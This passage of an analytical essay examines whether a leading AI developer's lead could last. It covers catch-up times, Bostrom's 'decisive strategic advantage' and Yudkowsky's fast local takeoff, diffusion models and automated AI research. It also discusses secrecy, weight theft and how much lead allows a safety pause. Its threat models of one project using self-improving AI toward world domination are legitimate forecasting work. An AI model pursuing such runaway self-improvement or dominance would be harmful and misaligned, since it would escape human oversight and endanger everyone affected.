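Percentages also cause confusion. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that leads in AI disappear within months, and cites a fall in the gap between American and Chinese systems from nine to two percent in 13 months. Leads have often been short, but a shrinking gap, whether measured in percent or points, doesn't show that rivals are catching up sooner.

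Catch-up times are most comparable within one domain and on one test. On the ECI, rivals took almost a year to match GPT-4 but only about three months to match later records, a difference too large for the scoring to explain. Between domains, only very large differences mean much. Deep Blue's rivals needed years to catch up, while o1's needed months, whichever of the competing dates is used. The times for GPT-3 (14 to 15 months) and AlphaFold 2 (19 months) are too close to rank, because counting HyperCLOVA and RoseTTAFold as the first rivals would change them to 12 and 7.5 months respectively and reverse the order.

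## Whether AI that builds AI could make a lead last

People did most of the research behind every landmark result so far, and people at other companies and universities did most of the work of catching up. Some writers expect the pattern to change once AI systems can do the research themselves. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI systems learn to do AI research, including choosing questions, running experiments and training new systems.
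2. The leading developer has such systems first, because its models are the best.
3. Its research speeds up, and the better models that result speed it up further.
4. A rival that is still only a few months behind on the calendar is then much further behind in ability.

If all four steps hold, past catch-up times are a poor guide to the future.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the extreme outcome a *decisive strategic advantage*, which is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for one project to achieve complete world domination.

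Bostrom thought that whether a lead lasted depended largely on how long AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In past races for important technologies, the runner-up had usually been a few months to a few years behind. If the transition took days or weeks, the first project would probably finish before the next one started. If it took decades, several projects would go through it together. For transitions of intermediate length, either outcome was possible.

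A big lead doesn't guarantee domination. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not take over the world. The leader also has to be able and willing to use its advantage before others catch up.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, began debating the question with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction of "a fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant within weeks or hours, and by "local" he meant that one system would get far ahead of all the others, instead of the whole field improving together. He argued that a system that improved its own design would also get better at improving it.

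Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about whether AI systems could trade improvements. Yudkowsky doubted that systems with different designs could easily exchange what they had learned, so he thought each improvement would stay with the system that made it. Hanson replied that new technologies begin with many incompatible designs and then settle on a few. Developers who use a common design can share improvements or sell them to each other, so he expected them to advance faster than a developer working alone, which has to make every improvement itself.

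Hanson was right that designs would converge. Nearly all competing companies build their language models on the Transformer, and Nvidia won its olympiad gold with methods that DeepSeek had published. But the leading companies keep their best methods secret and mostly sell access to finished models. A customer can train another model on a finished model's answers but doesn't learn how the developer trained the original. Yudkowsky's main prediction remains untested, because no publicly known system yet runs its own research without people.

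### Kokotajlo's gradual version

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could win without a sudden jump, even if many projects improved steadily side by side. By a "soft takeoff" he means roughly the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed.

An abstract of Kokotajlo's post puts the leading project's advantage at 0.3 to 3 years. Progress would be so fast that either lead would equal about 30 years of ordinary progress, which Kokotajlo thinks has been enough in the past for one country to dominate others. The project could preserve its lead partly by hoarding its innovations.

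Kokotajlo soon found a serious mistake in one of his main arguments. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he offered an improved version and recommended leaving the original post out of a retrospective on that year's writing.

According to the abstract, the argument fails if ideas also leak at least ten times as fast, which is a serious limitation. If AI speeds up imitation as much as invention, faster progress shortens the lead in calendar time and leaves the leader no further ahead than before.

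### A four-month lead after a threefold speed-up

In the invented case of developers A and B, the gap grew although the lag stayed the same. A sudden speed-up in research has the same effect. In another invented case, the follower is four months behind the leader, and each developer's research becomes three times as fast when its models reach the same threshold. Progress is measured in months of work at the ordinary speed.

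| Months after the leader reaches the threshold | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 | 4 months |
| 2 | 6 | −2 | 8 | 4 months |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 4 months |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 4 months |

The follower still reaches the threshold four months after the leader, but by then it is twelve months of ordinary progress behind. The gap then stays at twelve months because both now move at the same speed. If the leader's research kept accelerating, the gap would keep growing.

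*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a smoother acceleration. Its scale of AI ability runs from 0, the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With the same computing power, research is ten times as fast at 1 as at 0. Computing power also doubles every six months. At full speed, the leader needs 18 months to get from 0 to 1 but spends about 15 of them on the first half of the scale.

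In this model, a follower that starts six months behind the leader is 0.06 behind on the scale. If it stayed six months behind, it would be at 0.29 when the leader reached 1, a gap of about 0.71, or twelve times the initial gap. The result depends heavily on the assumed acceleration, which Gan chose for illustration.

Whether such a gap is decisive depends on what the extra progress lets the leader do. The AI Security Institute estimates that the length of security tasks a model can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, four months of progress lets a model handle tasks 1.8 times as long, and twelve months almost six times as long. This would be a big advantage in computer security, but would fall far short of world domination.

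### How diffusion limits the gap

In the threefold speed-up example, the follower learns nothing from the leader. Real followers learn by reading papers, hiring staff and distilling models. A simple way to include this learning is to assume that they close a fixed fraction of the gap every month.

Suppose the leader's research adds 3 units of progress a month and the follower's own research adds 1. The leader then gains *d* = 2 units a month on the follower before any diffusion. If diffusion closes a fraction *δ* of the gap each month, then

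next month's gap = this month's gap + *d* − *δ* × this month's gap.

The gap stops changing when *δ* × gap = *d*, so it settles at *d*/*δ*, which is 20 units if *δ* is 0.1 and 4 if *δ* is 0.5. A gap that started at 4 would stay there with the faster diffusion but grow to about 15.5 within a year with the slower one.

Once the gap has settled, the follower advances as fast as the leader, gaining 1 unit a month from its own research and 2 from diffusion. The next table shows what happens when both do research three times as fast.

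| Leader's research per month | Follower's own research per month | Fraction of gap closed per month (*δ*) | Gap settles at | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 20 | 6.7 months |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.3 months |
| 9 | 3 | 0.1 | 60 | 6.7 months |
| 9 | 3 | 0.5 | 12 | 1.3 months |
| 9 | 3 | 0.3 | 20 | 2.2 months |

If the pace of research triples and diffusion stays the same, the gap triples but the lag doesn't change. If the rate of diffusion, *δ*, also triples, from 0.1 to 0.3, the gap stays at 20 and the lag falls to 2.2 months. So diffusion keeps the gap from growing forever when the pace of research is constant, but faster research still widens the gap unless diffusion speeds up too.

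Automated research could push *δ* in either direction. A follower's AI systems could read every new paper and test its ideas within days. But a leader that relied on AI researchers would employ fewer people whom rivals could hire. It could also keep its best models internal, so nobody could distil them.

Gan uses the same kind of diffusion, with *δ* at about 10.6% a month. Gan chose this figure, rather than measuring it, to fit two judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads. The group judged that the follower is about six months behind and that it would need about twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped.

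### Whether software could keep improving itself

The speed-up may be more or less than threefold. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI could replace every remote worker in AI research. They assume the amount of hardware stays fixed, so all progress comes from better algorithms, data and training methods.

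They expect a developer with such systems to run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones today, which would speed up progress at first. Whether progress kept accelerating would depend on how much each software improvement made the automated researchers better, and how much harder the next improvement was to find.

The balance can be summarised by *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. If automated researchers do all the work and their output rises in proportion to the efficiency of the software, each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup> times as long as the one before. For example, if the first doubling takes six months and *r* = 2, the next three take about 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months, so progress accelerates. If *r* = 0.5, they take 12, 24 and 48 months, so progress slows.

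Eth and Davidson conclude that *r* is probably above 1, because AI software seems to have improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. Part of their evidence is OpenAI's finding that the best image recognition programs in 2017 needed an eighteenth of the computing power that equally good ones needed in 2012. But efficiency in one field is an imperfect measure of software as a whole, and a count of researchers leaves out the growing computing power they used for experiments.

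Computing power is also one of the two main obstacles that Eth and Davidson consider. A fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments a developer can run at once, however many automated researchers it has. The other obstacle is that training a new model can take months. They think developers could get around both, because better algorithms have let them run experiments and train models with less computing power. But developers have historically used a lot of computing power to find the most important advances, so it isn't clear that automated researchers could do without more of it.

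If Eth and Davidson are right, the first developer to automate its research could have dramatically better systems within months. A follower only three to six months behind, as the best open-weight models were in 2026, might start accelerating before the leader's acceleration ended, and it would catch up if the leader then reached a limit. A follower with far fewer chips would accelerate more slowly, because it could run fewer automated researchers and experiments.

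### Progress that rivals cannot see

A leader could also gain time by hiding what it has. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that each choose how fast to advance, from a stop to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the companies' full speed. When the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits.

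In the main kind of equilibrium studied, both companies race if the risk is low and both hold back if it is high. At risk levels in between, either outcome is possible. A company gains from being ahead, so restraint lasts only if neither company expects to gain enough from breaking it to make that worthwhile.

Fudenberg and Koh then assume that a company's progress stays invisible for a fixed time and brings profits and risk only when the company deploys the system. This makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a bigger lead before its competitor reacts. Suppose safety research moves at 40% of full speed and both companies have agreed to that pace. If one goes at full speed instead and its progress stays hidden for six months, it gains a lead of 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 months of full-speed progress.

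The model leaves out diffusion. It also gives companies a fixed top speed, so AI never makes research faster. If AI did speed up research, six months of secrecy would be worth more, and a company that expected automated research to give it a lasting lead would have a stronger reason to delay its releases.

### The evidence that leads are short

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri criticises governments for assuming that a burst of unregulated development would give them a lasting lead. People who make this assumption cite the cost of data centres, US restrictions on chip exports and the difficulty of moving customers between companies' platforms.

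Abiri replies that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Yet during 2024, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17.5 to 0.3 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 points on MATH, a set of competition problems. Abiri attributes this to cheaper training, open research and the movement of staff, and thinks that export controls may have encouraged Chinese companies to innovate.

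This shows that money and chips did not keep rivals far behind, but it's weaker evidence about how close they came, because both tests were running out of questions that could separate the best models. The comparison also ends in early 2025 and covers only a period when people did the research, so all of Abiri's figures could be right and automated research could still change the pattern.

Abiri answers Bostrom more directly. He says early rules on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology gave lasting advantages to the countries that followed them. But none of those technologies could do research to improve itself, which is the reason to expect AI to be different.

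The risk of theft is a better reason to doubt that a lead would last. Abiri points out that a country doesn't need to develop an advanced system if it can acquire one from somebody else. He cites *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, in which a foreign power steals the weights of an advanced model called Agent-2 and races to copy and scale it. Stealing the weights would close most of the gap at once, because the thief would also have the leader's automated researcher. The leader would still have an advantage if it had more chips to run copies on.

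### Automated research in 2026

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in AI ability is how much AI speeds up AI research. They suggest that forecasters who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of that research.

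Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still chose what to work on.

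These reports are evidence that AI is learning to do AI research, but not yet that research has become several times faster. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has also kept rising at a steady 14 points a year. At three times that pace, it would rise by 21 points in six months instead of 7 points. That difference is well outside the margin of error, so a tripling that lasted half a year should be easy to see.

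A rough calculation shows why large-scale automation may have had so little effect on speed. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and people do the rest at the same speed as before. Research is then 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. If *s* is 26%, research is only 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed requires automating half of the work, and tripling it requires automating two-thirds.

The calculation is only a rough guide to the real gain. Work that Claude leads still takes time, which reduces the gain, but automated researchers may also test ideas that people would never have had time for, which would increase it. A steady trend could also hide a speed-up if research is getting harder and automation is making up for it.

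The index also covers only models with published results, so faster progress inside a company might not show up in it for months. Sarma and colleagues want the leading companies to measure automation in a standard way, because outsiders can only infer it from indirect signs. But the companies may not want to share these figures, because they could help competitors or attract regulation.

The reports give little support to the idea that only one developer will automate AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their progress in the same month, and their public models have often been close in capability. If automation speeds up both companies, they may pull ahead of other developers without either gaining a lasting lead over the other.

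### How much room a lead gives for slowing down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could keep up. In the newsletter ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI quotes his claim that democracies can slow down only as far as US companies' lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, allows. If they slow down more, he argues, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible.

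It is tempting to conclude that a six-month lead allows a six-month pause. But a follower that learns from the leader also slows down when the leader does. In the diffusion example with *δ* = 0.1, the follower is 20 units and 6.7 months behind. If the leader stops, the follower at first gains 3 units a month, but only about 1 when it is nearly level, because there is little left to learn. It draws level after

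ln(1 + *δ* × gap / own research) / *δ* = ln(3) / 0.1 ≈ 11 months.

If the leader slows from 3 units a month to 2 instead of stopping, the gap shrinks to 10 units and stays there. The follower overtakes only if the leader slows to less than 1 unit a month, which is what the follower's own research adds.

Gan defines "catch-up time" as how long a leader could stop and still be ahead. In the main version of the model, a six-month lag gives a catch-up time of 12 months, because diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would need only six months, and one with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months. A six-month lead could therefore allow a pause of about four months to a year, and nobody has measured how much Chinese developers depend on diffusion.

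Policies that restrict diffusion could either lengthen or shorten the 12 months in Gan's model. Halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months. But if the follower does enough extra research of its own to start at the same speed as before, halving diffusion's share of its progress cuts the 12 months to 7.6. In that case, restrictions on distillation would give the leader less time to pause.

Qian objects that nobody has decided how large a lead would be enough. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down, and none had a clear answer. Qian infers from US policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". If so, "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

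Qian thinks this attitude comes partly from exaggerated fears about China's other strengths:

- **Talent.** Some well-known researchers have returned to China. But of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025.
- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power can't replace missing chips.
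- **Data.** Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so developers in both countries train largely on the same Western internet.

These are good reasons to doubt that China would suddenly speed up during an American slowdown. But they don't show that the present lead is large enough to last through one, because even a follower with no hidden strengths can close a gap of a few months if the leader stops for long enough.

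Qian's question can be answered only for a particular plan. A leader that pauses alone has to know how long it plans to stop. A leader that pauses under an agreement also has to know how quickly it could detect a violation and restart its own research. In Gan's model, the time available to do this shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding computing power and a secret project that starts later runs faster. A follower that started one at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. If it started after a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though neither side's AI had improved in the meantime. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a secret project would be in time at the beginning of the pause, but too late a year into it.
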